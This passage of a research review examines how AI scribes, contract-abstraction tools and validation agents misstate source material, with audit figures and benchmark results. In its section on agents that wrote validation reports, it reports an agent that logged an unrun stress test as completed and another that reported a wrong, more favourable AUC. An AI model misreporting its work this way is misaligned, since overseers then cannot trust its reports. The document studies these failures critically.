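Fox, a doctor who designed the audit, reviewed 21 of the verified errors without knowing which items the models had accepted, and upheld 20. A clinician with no other role in the study upheld 12 out of 12. But the clinicians also judged all 13 of the model-rejected candidates that the researchers had mixed in to be genuine errors, which makes their agreement less reassuring. In total, they accepted 45 of the 46 items they saw. The models may have rejected a great many real errors, or clinicians may usually agree when someone shows them a possible error and asks whether it is one. The study's design can't separate these explanations.

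Other evidence suggests that asking more clinicians would not produce a clear answer. In another 2026 study (Bergman and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues), ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in notes were real. Their agreement was 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Overall quality scores can be even less consistent. Walker and colleagues (2017) had raters score 220 emergency notes twice on a widely used nine-item scale. The correlation between raters was 0.07, so a note's score depended mainly on who read it.

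The audit has further limits. AI models both found and verified the errors, and nobody knows how many errors all twelve passes missed. The panel ran only once, so the variation between runs is also unknown. Fox works at Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI output and benefits if buyers stop trusting the error rates that vendors quote. The measurements used none of Composo's commercial products, and the team has published its prompts, code and findings. The team has not published the scribes' notes or named the scribe products, so outsiders can repeat the method on other notes but can't fully recheck these counts.

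### Why human audits find mostly omissions

When people audit notes, most of the errors they find are usually omissions. In a study by Biro and colleagues (2025), omissions made up 54% of one scribe's errors and 83% of another's. Anderson and colleagues (2025) put the share at 76.3% across five products. The highest figure, 86.3%, is from *Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (2024), in which Kernberg, Gold and Mohan had ChatGPT-4 write notes from transcripts. The audit by Fox and colleagues is an exception, with a share of 23.1%.

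Part of the gap comes from how the reviewers searched. For each of their 14 simulated visits, Kernberg, Gold and Mohan had two clinical experts list the key facts that a note should contain, and they scored ChatGPT-4's notes against the list. This is a good way to find missing facts, because each one leaves an item unchecked. The models in the newer audit could reject an omission as unimportant or because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. The researchers examined 40 rejected omissions and found that the models had rejected 10 because the fact appeared elsewhere. A doctor might still count some of these as errors, for example if an allergy was missing from the "allergies" section. The companion study *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) finds that AI judges are generally poor at detecting omissions, which may have lowered the 23.1% further.

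Fox and colleagues' experiment only partly supports their argument that differences in method could produce a spread as large as the one between the published audits. Changing the instruction moved the omission share from 22.3% to 28.2%, and the largest gap between any two of their review standards was 11.6 percentage points, whereas the published shares are up to 32 points apart. The two products in Biro and colleagues' study differed by 29 points even though the same reviewers judged both, so the products probably matter a good deal. Fox and colleagues' experiment also used a fixed list of candidates, so it could not test the effect of looking for errors in a different way.

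A high omission share can also result from an improvement. A scribe with eight omissions and eight inventions has an omission share of 50%. If an update removes six of the inventions, the share rises to 80%, although the number of omissions has not changed.

### Sentences, notes and doctors

The lowest rates come from counting errors per sentence. In a study by Asgari and colleagues (2025), which Fox and colleagues describe as affiliated with a vendor, 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. This rate can be consistent with errors in one note out of three. If a note has 30 sentences and each independently has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, the chance that none does is 0.9853³⁰, or about 64%, so about 36% of such notes would contain at least one. The real figure would be lower if hallucinations cluster in a few difficult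 consultations.

Asgari and colleagues also found that the notes omitted something from 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. Those sentences include greetings, repetition and small talk that no note should contain. Dividing by the number of clinically important facts instead would have given a higher percentage. Sentence rates work well for comparing two versions of a scribe on the same material, but they are less useful to a doctor, who has to sign the whole note.

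Other researchers rely on the physicians who saw the patients. For *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) had 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis rate 356 drafts from their own clinics in the summer of 2024, usually on the day of the visit. An omission was anything the physician would have included when writing the note without AI. The physicians found that 18% of the drafts had an omission, 11.5% had a hallucination, and 5.3% had an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan. Another listed an anxiety drug that the patient's spouse was taking. A third included an instruction to take a medicine for one month, although the physician had made continuing it conditional.

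Like the physicians in the Stanford pilot, they judged drafts about their own patients, so they may have overlooked some omissions. They had also volunteered to try the scribe.

At Davis, 32% of the drafts had at least one problem, almost the same rate as in the three-product audit. The match is probably a coincidence. Nearly half of the omissions that the Davis physicians reported had the mildest severity rating, while most of the errors that survived the strict AI review were serious enough to affect care under the audit's own rubric. Other studies report similar figures that measure different things. A vendor's study by Palm and colleagues (2025) used a single yes-or-no question and reported hallucinations in 31% of its AI notes. In *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a 2025 survey of UK GPs, 32% of the 141 who used a scribe said that errors occurred often or always, but this share of doctors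 can't be converted into a share of notes.

### Ontario's test and the patients' stories

Officials in Ontario counted products instead. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), the province's purchasing agency tested scribes before approving them by giving every vendor the same two simulated recordings. Medical professionals then assessed the resulting notes. All 20 approved scribes made errors. Nine invented information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes, but only six did so in both. The share of products that missed these details is therefore 85% if one incomplete note is enough to count, or 30% if both notes must be incomplete.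 The report's chart uses the lower number.

This test is good evidence that errors are not confined to a few weak products, but two recordings are far too few to show how often any product makes them. A single indistinct drug name could also explain many of the 12 medication errors. On the other hand, the vendors generated the notes out of the evaluators' sight. They declared that they had not edited the notes, but they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. If they did, ordinary performance would be worse than the test results. *If AI scribes were the test run*, an article by doctors in Healthy Debate, argues that this reliance on vendors' own information is a more important finding than the hallucinations.

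In England, the best-known errors are ones that patients noticed. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), from the patient watchdog Healthwatch England, includes a commissioned poll of 4,039 adults, but its evidence about mistakes comes from 44 people who chose to send in their experiences. One of them, a healthcare professional, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary of their own appointment. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports several more of the watchdog's cases. In one, the word "null" was dropped from a test result of "null demyelination", which means no sign of a type of nerve damage found in multiple sclerosis, leaving the patient with an incorrect diagnosis. Another summary recorded that a doctor told a patient to continue Prozac, which that doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed.

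Forty-four self-selected stories can't establish an error rate, but they do show that some errors get past the professional and reach the patient, which audits of unedited drafts can't show. There may be many more such errors that nobody connects with a scribe. Nearly 90% of the people in the poll with a recent appointment were not aware of a scribe being used, although in many cases there may not have been one.

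### Doctors' own notes are a poor answer key

An error rate for scribes is hard to interpret without a rate for clinicians. Healthwatch England says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer mistakes than clinicians, and the three-product audit had no clinicians' notes for comparison.

*Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* gives some idea of how accurate notes are when clinicians write them. It compared the notes from 49 filmed visits at US veterans' clinics with transcripts of the visits. The notes left out most of the issues patients raised. Nearly half of the notes contained information or observations that reviewers could not verify, and four had no concluding assessment and plan. Yet the reviewers gave the notes an average of more than 4 out of 5 on every quality item except thoroughness.

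Some of the unverifiable statements may have come from the chart or an earlier visit. A scribe that has only the recording cannot draw on those sources, so a similar statement in its draft is more likely to be invented. The two rates are therefore not directly comparable.

The veterans' clinics also show why a clinician's note is an unreliable standard for judging AI drafts. If researchers score drafts by their similarity to the note, a draft that includes a complaint the clinician left out will score lower than one that omits it. The heart surgeons in Gao and colleagues' study made a similar mistake when they penalised correct dates because the doctor's note had them wrong.

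Direct comparisons mostly favour notes written by people. Palm and colleagues asked the same question about both kinds of note and found hallucinations in 20% of physicians' notes and 31% of AI notes. Reddy and colleagues (2026) had 11 AI scribes and 18 people write up five standard cases, and blinded raters scored the AI notes lower on every aspect of quality. But 55% of the scribe users in *Ambient AI in Primary Care* thought the AI notes were better than standard ones. These users had chosen to use a scribe, so they may be easier to please, but they also know how good their own notes are at the end of a long clinic.

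### What to ask about an error rate

- What is it a share of: sentences, notes, errors, products or doctors?
- Did the reviewers compare the draft with a recording or transcript, with another note, or with their own memory?
- What did they do with doubtful cases, and did a fact count as missing if it appeared under the wrong heading?
- Did they start from a list of facts that the note should contain, or only read what was there?
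- How well did the reviewers agree with each other, and did any of them work for a company with something to sell?
- Did the scribe have the patient's record, and were the consultations like the ones it will be used for?
- What rate do clinicians' own notes get by the same method?

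## What do AI-drafted contract abstracts get wrong?

An AI-drafted contract abstract can have all the kinds of error that discharge summaries have, but researchers have studied contracts differently. Clinicians have audited finished notes and summaries, while legal researchers mostly ask a model to pull particular terms out of a single agreement and compare its answers with those of lawyers. That is only part of abstracting a real lease, which may come with several amendments. As with clinical notes, the error rates also depend heavily on how strict the scoring is.

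### Why agreements are hard to abstract

The current terms of an agreement are often spread across several places. An amendment can replace a clause in a single sentence and leave the text of the original lease unchanged. A term such as "Operating Expenses" may be defined forty pages before the clause that uses it, and how much the tenant pays depends on that definition. An exception usually follows the rule it limits, sometimes in a different section that begins "Notwithstanding Section 12". Many of the figures are in exhibits at the back, so the rent clause may only refer to Exhibit C.

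A model that receives the whole file still has to work out which passages belong together. If the software first searches for relevant passages and gives the model only those, the model may never receive the amendment. The available tests mostly don't cover this problem. *A Few Good Clauses*, for example, used single contracts and lists amendments, exhibits and schedules among the documents future tests should include.

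### A lease with one amendment

In an invented example, a shop lease sets the rent at $50,000 for the first year and raises it by 3% every year after that. After four increases, the rent for year 5 would be $50,000 × 1.03⁴, or $56,275. But before the first increase, the landlord and tenant sign a two-page amendment that raises the rent with inflation instead, by at most 5% a year. Inflation is 4% every year, so the correct rent for year 5 is $50,000 × 1.04⁴, or $58,493.

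The AI draft gives the rent for year 5 as $56,275. A landlord who bills from this abstract will undercharge by about $2,200 that year and about $5,400 in total over years 2 to 5.

A reviewer who checks the draft against the lease will find the 3% clause, confirm the arithmetic and approve the figure. The discharge summaries that reported an earlier plan as the final one had the same problem. To catch the error, the reviewer has to know that the amendment exists and check whether it affects the rent.

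### Five more ways to misstate the lease

Changing one verb can turn a choice into a duty. Suppose the lease says the landlord "may" contribute up to $20,000 towards fitting out the shop, but the abstract says "shall". The tenant's finance team will then budget for money the landlord is free to refuse. The opposite change is just as dangerous. If the lease says the tenant "shall" insure the premises but the abstract says "may", the tenant might decide not to.

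Drafts can also drop a condition or a carve-out, which is an exception to a general rule. For example, a lease might require the landlord's consent before the tenant transfers it, except when the new tenant is a company in the same group. If the abstract omits the exception, the tenant may delay a reorganisation while waiting for permission it doesn't need. Lawyers make this mistake too. Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report*, a February 2025 comparison of lawyers and legal AI tools, included a question about whether a contract allowed termination for cause or breach. The lawyers correctly answered that it did, but they left out the period allowed in some circumstances for fixing the breach first, which all the AI tools included in their answers.

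A missing cap may make no difference for years. If the abstract of the amended lease says that rent rises with inflation but omits the 5% maximum, all its figures are correct as long as inflation stays at 4%. If inflation were 8% a year, the abstract would lead to a rent of $68,024 in year 5, when the tenant owes $60,775. A missing unit causes similar trouble, because a service charge of "$4 per square foot" could be monthly or yearly, a twelvefold difference.

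A draft may also replace a contract's actual term with the usual market one. If most similar leases require six months' notice to renew and this one requires nine, a tenant who relies on an abstract that lists six will lose the right to stay. *Generative Gap Filling* shows how strongly models favor the usual term. The researchers removed a negotiated term from real contracts and had models predict it from the remaining text. The models were right 88% of the time, compared with 59% for experienced lawyers. They were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed to something unusual. The researchers estimated that about two-thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work.

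This was a test of guessing, whereas a model that drafts an abstract normally has the clause in its input and should do much better. But if it overlooks the clause, or never receives the exhibit that contains it, its guess will look reasonable and will most likely be wrong in contracts where the parties departed from the usual terms.

Finally, the draft may report a clause that the contract doesn't contain, which can happen when a real clause resembles the missing one. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) describes a confidentiality agreement in which the recipient promises to use the information only as the agreement allows. The question was whether the agreement states that the recipient gets no rights in the information. The expert label is "not mentioned", because a limit on use differs from a statement about rights, but a hurried reader could easily confuse the two.

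Wrongly believing that a contract contains a clause can be expensive. Construction contracts often include a waiver of consequential damages, an agreement not to claim for knock-on losses such as lost profits. In *Perini Corp. v. Greate Bay Hotel & Casino*, the contract lacked this waiver, which led to a liability of $14.5 million, more than twenty times the contract's fee. An abstract that listed the waiver because such contracts often include one would have hidden that risk.

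### How often models get clauses wrong

*LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) measured several of these errors using CUAD, a public collection of 510 commercial contracts in which experts have marked 41 types of clause. Two commercial models (Google's Gemini 3 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.2) and two openly available ones (Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B) each read every contract in full three times. For each type of clause, the model had to extract the relevant text or report that the contract had no such clause. This produced 249,252 answers.

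Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then acted as the judge and compared each extracted clause with the experts' version. Its instructions were to reject any answer that differed in amounts, dates, duties, negations or exceptions. The first four columns below show how often the judge rejected the extracted text when the model being tested had correctly found the clause. The last two show errors about whether a clause was in the contract.

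| Model | Amounts and limits | Duties and rights | Names and governing law | Dates and periods | Absent clauses reported as present | Present clauses missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.5% | 67.3% | 36.0% | 29.5% | 19.1% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.3% | 64.8% | 44.3% | 29.7% | 11.8% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.8% | 69.1% | 39.3% | 29.0% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3% | 73.6% | 46.9% | 35.1% | 7.7% | 18.0% |

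Across all clause types, the judge rejected between 50.9% and 56.5% of the clauses. Rejection rates were about 40 percentage points higher for amounts and duties than for dates. Part of the reason is that a date is usually a single value, while a clause about a duty may have a verb, a trigger, an exception and a limit on its scope, and a model can get any of them wrong. Rejection rates also varied among duties, from 42.7% for the right to terminate without a reason to 88.6% for services after termination.

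Llama 3.3 70B reported the fewest absent clauses as present, which makes it seem the most cautious. But it also missed 52.8% of the clauses about amounts, and it found and correctly reported only 12.1% of them. An abstract that leaves "cap on liability" blank can mislead its reader if the contract has a cap.

The rates in the first four columns are too high to treat as the share of clauses a lawyer would call wrong. The judge saw only the two answers, not the contract, so it had to reject any answer that quoted a real exception the experts had not marked. Yadav and Gurugubelli did not check the judge's decisions against those of experts. Between 62% and 71% of the rejections, depending on the model, were for differences of "scope", which the judge's instructions don't define. The label could cover anything from a serious misreading to a quotation that starts one sentence too early.

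The ranking of clause types is more reliable than the percentages because all four models did worst on amounts and duties. But a strict judge will find more to object to in a long clause than in a date, which could skew the ranking.

### Adding conditions and dropping them

GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-32B had almost the same rate of rejected clauses (51.8% and 52.1%), but GPT-5.2 more often added conditions than omitted them, while Qwen3-32B did the reverse. Compared with the experts' version, the judge found an extra condition in 21.0% of GPT-5.2's rejected clauses and a missing one in only about 5%. For Qwen3-32B, 23.7% of the rejected clauses lacked a condition and about 3.5% had an extra one.

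Yadav and Gurugubelli conclude that GPT-5.2 tends to invent conditions. They consider this the safer error wherever a missed duty creates liability, because a reviewer can see an addition and reject it. But the judge had no access to the contract, so some of these "invented" conditions may be actual contract language that the experts did not mark. The finding about Qwen3-32B is more reliable, because the text the experts marked comes from the contracts.

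Outright mistakes seem to be much less common than problems of scope. For GPT-5.2, at most about 12% of rejections were for reasons other than scope differences or conditions, including wrong amounts, wrong dates and changes from "may" to "shall".

Yadav and Gurugubelli attribute some of the errors in amounts to patterns the models learned in training, such as liability caps usually being $5 million or $10 million. This is plausible and fits the results of *Generative Gap Filling*, but they did not test it directly. They point out that the models did badly on amounts even though the instructions explained what does not count as each type of clause. But those explanations were about recognising a clause and would not have stopped a model from reporting the wrong figure.

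### What a debate between models changed

In a second experiment, Yadav and Gurugubelli had copies of Gemma 4, a small open model from Google, check each other's work on 120 of the contracts. After a first extraction, a "Skeptic" copy challenged each answer with questions suited to the type of clause. For a duty, the questions covered whether the verb was unchanged and whether every exception was there. A "Supporter" had to defend the answer with exact quotations from the contract. A "Verifier" then searched the contract independently, and another copy made the final decision. The system could add a clause only if the Verifier found it and the debaters agreed, and it could not delete a clause the Verifier had confirmed.

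The number of absent clauses reported as present fell from 524 to 287, or from 4.4 to 2.4 per contract. The system also missed slightly fewer of the clauses that were present. But the number of clauses with wrong content barely changed, from 642 to 641. Yadav and Gurugubelli suggest this is because every role used the same underlying model. Copies of a model share the same biases, so they tend to misread a clause in the same way.

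The debate itself may not have produced the improvement. The Skeptic and the Supporter eventually agreed in 99.94% of cases, and most debates finished in the first round, so the Verifier's independent search may account for much of the improvement. The experiment had only one run and no comparison with a debate that used general questions.

Yadav and Gurugubelli also report that even their best system contradicted the source in 58.6% of the clauses it found. That figure includes the invented clauses, and without them it works out at about 49%. If the judge was right, a lawyer would still have a lot of text to correct.

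### Contradictions inside the contract

Some contracts contradict themselves, such as a lease that gives the tenant 60 days to fix a breach in one section and 90 in another. The contract supports an abstract that reports only the 60 days, but the reader needs to know about both periods. Roy Choudhury and his colleagues at Arizona State University tested whether models detect such contradictions.

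In *Better Call CLAUSE*, Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues (2025) used a model to plant five kinds of flaws in commercial contracts and confidentiality agreements: ambiguity, omission, inconsistent terminology, broken structure and direct contradiction. Each flaw clashed with either another part of the document or the law. The resulting collection, CLAUSE, has about 7,500 altered contracts with 23,955 changes.

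In the simplest test, four models had to answer yes or no to whether a document contained any discrepancy. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest on the commercial contracts and flagged more than 90% of the altered ones. But only about half of the contracts it flagged had been altered, roughly the share it would have got by answering yes every time. The published figures imply that it also flagged about 95% of the originals. Some of those flags may have been correct, because real contracts contain flaws of their own, but flagging nearly every contract doesn't help a reviewer decide where to look.

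The models also had to point to each flaw and explain it. LLM judges gave the explanations about 4 out of 5 for clarity and between 1.4 and 2.6 for completeness. When the flaw involved a conflict with the law, even the best model named the right law less than 14% of the time. When shown a worked example, the models missed fewer flaws but raised more false alarms. Omissions that created a legal problem were especially hard to detect in the confidentiality agreements, where Llama 3.3 70B scored 9.3 out of 100 on a combined measure of missed flaws and false alarms.

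The models in this test are now old, and the test has weaknesses. A legal expert confirmed that the categories of flaw were realistic, but three language-technology researchers, not lawyers, checked the individual changes and approved 98.58% of those they saw. Roy Choudhury and colleagues describe the 13,275 checked changes as 25% of the collection, but they would be more than half of a collection of 23,955, so at least one of the numbers is wrong. The results are better evidence of the four models' habits, such as flagging everything, than of how many contradictions a current product would miss.

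### Tests against lawyers

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, compared four commercial tools with lawyers on questions and documents from large US law firms. The lawyers were independent practitioners who received the work as an ordinary assignment and did not know it was part of a study.

The extraction test had 30 questions about 29 documents, with 204 points to check. A good answer had to contain the exact text and its location. The lawyers scored 71.1%, and the tools scored 75.1%, 73.2%, 69.2% and 64.0%. Each score has a margin of error of a little over 3 points, so the two best tools and the lawyers scored about the same.

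All the tools did well when they had to copy one clearly labelled clause from a short document. They had more trouble when the answer was in several places or used different wording from the question. One question asked for all text about disclaimers of warranties. Every tool found at least one of the contract's three such clauses, but none found all three. Another question asked for a "most favored nation" clause, which promises a customer terms at least as good as any other customer's. The contract didn't use that name, but it promised treatment "no less favorable" than other customers received. The lawyers and one tool found the clause, one tool returned an irrelevant passage, and the others found nothing.

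In the question most like real abstracting, the tools and lawyers had to extract 40 fields across three credit agreements. Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel did best, with 61.7% correct. The lawyers got 39.2% right, and the other three tools got 40%, 36.7% and 11.7%. This was a single question, but it suggests that lawyers' abstracts, like doctors' notes, are an unreliable standard for grading AI drafts.

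The test also has limits. An LLM judge scored the answers, and at least one of the participants was a Vals AI customer. The companies could withdraw their products before publication, and LexisNexis did, so the published scores may over-represent tools that performed well. The products have also had well over a year and a half to change.

*A Few Good Clauses* reports a newer test of which fields are difficult. The top score went to a product from Onit, the company that ran the test, so that ranking is not good evidence. But Onit also tested five general-purpose models from other companies, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on 24 contracts that at least two lawyers had labelled. The scores below combine the share of a model's answers that were right with the share of the right answers it found, and 1 is perfect.

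| Field | Lowest and highest score among the five models |
|---|---|
| Parties | 0.970–0.980 |
| Governing law | 0.923–0.977 |
| Limitations of liability | 0.684–0.933 |
| Date of signing | 0.615–0.737 |
| Total contract value | 0.600–0.700 |
| Annual contract value | 0.250–0.476 |

Money was the hardest category for every model. Models may have lost some marks only because of formatting, since the scoring did not convert dates or currencies to a standard form. The scoring was lenient on long clauses. An answer counted as correct if it overlapped with the lawyers' text, so a model could copy a limitation of liability, leave out its main exception and still get full marks. The judge in *LegalHalluLens* would have rejected the same answer. This difference in scoring probably explains much of the gap between the two studies' results on liability clauses.

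*ContractEval* (2025) tested 19 models on 41 categories of clause and counted how often each model wrongly answered "no related clause". A tool can make this mistake often and still look accurate overall, because most contracts lack many of these clauses and "no related clause" is frequently the right answer.

### From accurate fields to faulty abstracts

Suppose a tool gets 97% of fields right, about as well as the best models in the Onit test did on the parties and the governing law, the easiest fields in the table. If an abstract has 40 fields and each has an independent 3% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.97⁴⁰, or about 30%. About 70% of abstracts would have at least one error, and the average abstract would have 1.2 errors.

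For nine in ten abstracts to be free of errors, the tool would have to get about 99.7% of fields right. The requirement is this high because an abstract's chance of containing an error depends as much on the number of fields as on the accuracy per field. If each abstract had ten fields and the tool got 97% of fields right, only about 26% of abstracts would have an error.

As with the sentence rates for clinical notes, clustered errors would lower the 70%. If every field in the bad abstracts were wrong, only 3% of abstracts would have any errors. Real errors probably cluster somewhat, so 70% is probably too high for a tool with this accuracy. But accuracy on amounts and exceptions is probably lower than 97%, and a wrong rent matters more than a misspelt party name. A property manager can learn little about the risk of relying on the abstract from a percentage that gives both errors the same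 weight.

### When a court filing misdescribes a real source

Lawyers also use language models to draft documents for court, and the best-known failures involve cases that don't exist. Corbo (2026), in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents*, describes a lawyer who submitted a brief written with ChatGPT that cited more than half a dozen invented precedents. An opponent or a judge can catch this kind of error by looking up the case.

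A filing can instead cite a real decision and misstate what the court decided. For example, a court might have ruled that a landlord may end a lease over unpaid rent after giving the tenant written notice and ten days to pay. A brief that cites the decision for the rule that "a landlord may end a lease over unpaid rent" omits the notice and the ten days. Because the citation is correct and the decision is about unpaid rent, a reviewer has to read the decision to notice the omission, just as they have to read the amendment to notice the wrong rent.

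Legal research software that retrieves real decisions should invent fewer cases, but it can still misread the decisions it retrieves. Magesh and colleagues (2025), whom Yadav and Gurugubelli cite, found that commercial legal tools that use retrieval still hallucinate. Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a follow-up study, put 200 US legal research questions to four AI products. It scored each answer's correctness separately from its support, which makes sense because an answer can cite a real case and still be wrong about the law.

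A filing can misdescribe the case record in the same way. If a witness said "I don't remember signing it" and the brief says that he denied signing it, the page reference will lead to the right testimony but the statement will be false. In the original Vals study, two AI tools answered 30 questions about six court transcripts, most of them scanned and some badly laid out. The tools met 64.8% and 77.8% of the requirements for a correct answer, compared with 53.7% for the lawyers. They still missed 35.2% and 22.2% of them, and a lawyer who used their answers in a brief would have had to check the transcript to find out which ones.

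## What do AI-drafted model-risk memos get wrong?

Nobody seems to have published an audit of AI-drafted model-risk memos from a real bank, so there is no error rate to compare with those for discharge summaries and contract abstracts. The available evidence shows what kinds of mistakes to look for, but not how often they occur. It consists of a 2025 demonstration in which software wrote validation reports on public data, some tests on other financial documents, and a proposed method for testing such software that has no results yet.

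### What the memo is for

A model-risk memo records "effective challenge", which means independent expert criticism of a model. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) describes how validators compare the model's specification with the code, try inputs at the edges of its range, check predictions against what happened, and write up the findings. The bank then approves the model, restricts its use, or rejects it.

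A model-risk memo draws mainly on the developers' document, the code, the data, the test output and the findings of earlier validations. These can disagree, and the developers' document needs particular care because it contains the claims the validator is supposed to test. An AI draft that accurately repeats those claims matches that document but provides no independent check of them.

In an invented example from Ahmadi Achachlouei's test material, the developers of a credit model write that its calibration is acceptable, meaning that it predicts about as many defaults as occur. But in the outcome data, one group of borrowers had 45 defaults where the model predicted 20. If an AI draft repeats the developers' claim, a reviewer who checks only their note will find support for it and approve it.

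Combined figures for all borrowers can hide a problem like this. Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) warn in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* that averages can conceal rare but severe failures, and recommend reporting results by category along with the worst cases. Their paper is about validating AI systems, but the advice suits credit models just as well.

### Five ways to misstate the evidence

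Suppose a bank is validating version 3 of a model that predicts loan defaults. A common measure of such models is AUC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The examples in this table are invented, and the last column gives the evidence that AI drafts make each kind of mistake.

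| Mistake | Source record | AI draft | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metric from an old version | AUC of 0.81 for version 2 and 0.74 for version 3 | "The model has an AUC of 0.81." | Inferred from other financial documents |
| Failed test described as a limitation | The model failed its calibration test for self-employed borrowers | "Calibration for self-employed borrowers is a known limitation." | Inferred from clinical summaries |
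| Planned test reported as done | "Stress test scheduled for June" | "Stress testing confirmed that the model is stable." | A similar case in a published validation log |
| Compliance asserted without evidence | No comparison with the bank's policy | "The model complies with bank policy." | A documented case in the same log |
| Earlier finding left out | An unresolved finding that income data are unreliable | No mention of income data | Inferred from clinical summaries |

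The first mistake is plausible because a bank's files often cover several versions of a model. *Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026) found that four AI products sometimes relied on outdated information when they recommended stocks. This is only weak support, because a stock recommendation is very different from a model-risk memo.

Calling a failed test a limitation could change the decision, because a failure may require the developers to fix the model or the bank to restrict its use, whereas a limitation may need only a sentence in the memo. The closest documented parallel is the clinical summary that described severe aortic stenosis as "moderate". There is more reason to expect missing findings, since omissions were the most common error in most of the studies of discharge summaries. A memo may also omit an old finding because it is in a separate file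 that nobody gave to the AI.

### The agents that wrote validation reports

*Agentic AI Systems Applied to Tasks in Financial Services* (Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan, 2025) gives the most detailed public example. The researchers worked at Discover Financial Services, a US card company, but used only public data. They built two teams of agents, which are language models that can use tools such as a program for running code. One team built models to detect card fraud, approve card applications and predict loan defaults. The other validated those models and wrote reports. A person assigned the tasks and could send work back. The language models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-R1, all now outdated.

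Okpala and colleagues published the loan-default model's validation log. Its best-supported conclusion is that the results were reproducible. An agent retrained the model with the same settings and got an AUC of 0.9514, compared with the original 0.9516.

The conclusions about compliance are much weaker. One agent compared the modelling team's documentation with an "organizational modeling guide" and reported that the team had followed the guide closely. But another agent had written the documentation, and the guide was an illustrative one, also generated by AI. The comparison could show that the two documents described the same steps, but not that anyone had carried them out properly.

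A second agent listed the nine inputs that most influenced the model and concluded that the model appeared "compliant with standard practice". Such a list shows what the model relies on, but not whether the data are suitable or the model meets any particular standard. Two of the top four inputs were the loan's grade and its interest rate, which usually reflect a lender's own view of the risk. The agent did not ask how much the model added to that view, as a sceptical validator might have.

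For the stress test, an agent altered the input data to check whether the model would still work, but it never ran the model on the altered data. The log still recorded the task as completed successfully. The supervisor noticed that there were no results and told the agent to run the test again. An AI draft based on the first status message could have reported a test that never took place.

The second run produced results, but the agent copied one of them wrongly. The test output gives an AUC of 0.766 for shifted inputs, but the agent's final answer gives 0.823, which the output lists as the AUC for a different test with extreme values. (The output also gives a conflicting AUC of 0.907 for that test.) The mistake makes the model look more robust than it was, and the supervisor ended the task without correcting it. The error may have happened when the researchers prepared the log for publication.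 Either way, the accuracy, F1 score and precision next to it are all correct, so nothing in the published answer would make a reader suspicious.

Okpala and colleagues say they "meticulously verified each output" by running the agents' work side by side in a separate Python environment, and found the results consistent and accurate. They don't report how many statements they checked or how many errors they found. They mention a 1–10% chance that an output will not match expectations, but give no measurement to support it. The wrong AUC suggests that they checked less thoroughly than they describe, or that they checked mainly the code and not the sentences and figures the agents wrote from it.

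The review of the validation team's work was also not very independent. The agent that judged it was a copy of the modelling team's judge with added instructions about risk management. Its report mentions the "top 10" inputs, although the list has nine. Copies of a model tend to miss the same errors. In the contract experiment, a debate between copies left the number of wrong clauses almost unchanged.

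People make similar mistakes. The article itself says that 78.18% of the loans are in the class it defines as defaults, but its published accuracy, precision and recall are only possible together if about 22% of the loans defaulted. The agent that explored the data had correctly reported that one class made up 78.18% of the total, without specifying which.

### Errors in reading company filings

A memo depends on copying figures correctly. In *Can AI be trusted with financial data?*, Marcelo Farr, William Johnson, Ariel Markelevich and Alexis Montecinos tested how well a language model could look up 26 figures in 5,000 annual reports that US-listed companies filed between 2014 and 2023. The model received each report as plain text, as a web page (HTML) or in XBRL, a format that labels every figure with its meaning, period and unit. Markelevich (2025) groups the results by where the figures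 appear in the report, and Lugo, in *XBRL Cuts AI Errors in Reading Company Filings, Study Finds*, gives the overall rates.

| Location of the figure | Errors with plain text | Errors with HTML | Errors with XBRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main financial statements | 16.99% | 14.70% | 9.46% |
| Notes to the statements | 29.19% | 28.45% | 7.37% |
| Overall | 18.24% | 15.75% | 9.19% |

The plain-text and HTML rates are probably more relevant to memos, because development documents and old validation reports rarely have such labels. The results date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better, although Markelevich told Lugo that a newer version of Google's Gemini made more mistakes in some areas, especially with HTML.

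Many of the errors were errors of scale, such as reading thousands as millions. These affected 8.16% of answers from plain text but only 0.11% of those from XBRL, where companies must enter full dollar amounts. Invented figures accounted for less than 2% when the model had the filing. More often, the model took a real figure from the wrong line. A reviewer who searches the filing will find that figure, so they also have to check its label, period and unit. The same applies to an AUC taken from version 2 of a credit model when the memo is about another version.

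AI systems can still fail when they have all the data they need. *Cognitive Load and Information Processing in Financial Markets* (2025) reports a test of six AI systems on 432 questions about filings. When the systems had the full XBRL data, which contained every necessary figure, 94.2% of their answers were correct and properly supported. With passages found by keyword search, they declined to answer 22.5% of the time. With HTML that preserved the tables, they declined only 3.4% of the time, but more of their attempts contained wrong values or calculations. A drafting tool that leaves fewer blanks in a memo may therefore have filled some in incorrectly.

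### Errors in written reasons for a decision

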